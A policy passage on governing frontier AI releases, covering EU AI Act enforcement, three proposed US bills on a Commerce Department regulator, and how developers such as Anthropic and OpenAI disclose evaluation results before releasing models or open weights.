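The European Commission has a clearer legal basis, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, so these powers may come too late for open weights, since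 the Commission can't remove every copy that has already been downloaded.

Three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the publication Transformer, sets out how they differ:

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
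| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm by models, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

None of the three bills had become law by early December. The MONITOR Act deals most directly with open weights, because a regulator would decide whether to allow release before anyone could download them. The regulator would need enough specialists to decide promptly, and the existing American testing centre is short of money. Prior approval would be easier to justify for models that exceed a published threshold than for every new version. American law also couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad.

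### How much to publish

A developer can publish a lot about a model without releasing it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, its first for a model that wasn't commercially available. Outsiders could examine the account, although most of them couldn't repeat the tests.

OpenAI made sensible choices about what to disclose. It published Astra's scores, the thresholds for its biology tests and a summary of Irregular's findings. It withheld the names of the products the model had broken into and how the attacks worked, because the makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. It showed its detailed biological scenarios only to selected outside experts.

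The decision to release Astra rested largely on its safeguards, but OpenAI's public account only summarises the internal report on them, which contains details attackers might use. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the most important part of the argument for release. A regulator or independent evaluator could read the internal report and publish its own judgement of whether the evidence supports the decision.

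Research itself can create risk. Anthropic suspects that its models would be better at locating people if they had fewer restrictions, but it has not tested this. Publishing the suspicion warns policymakers without giving stalkers a tested method.

The developer of an open model should publish its main test results and allow time for outside criticism before it publishes the weights, because it cannot tighten access afterwards if a result proves wrong. OpenAI gave early notice of Astra's possible abilities in August, but published the full system card on the day of release. It later corrected the model's scores on a medical test that it had set up wrongly. The mistake had nothing to do with weapons, but a similar one in a cyber or biology test could affect the release decision. If the model is closed, the developer can still tighten access after such a correction.
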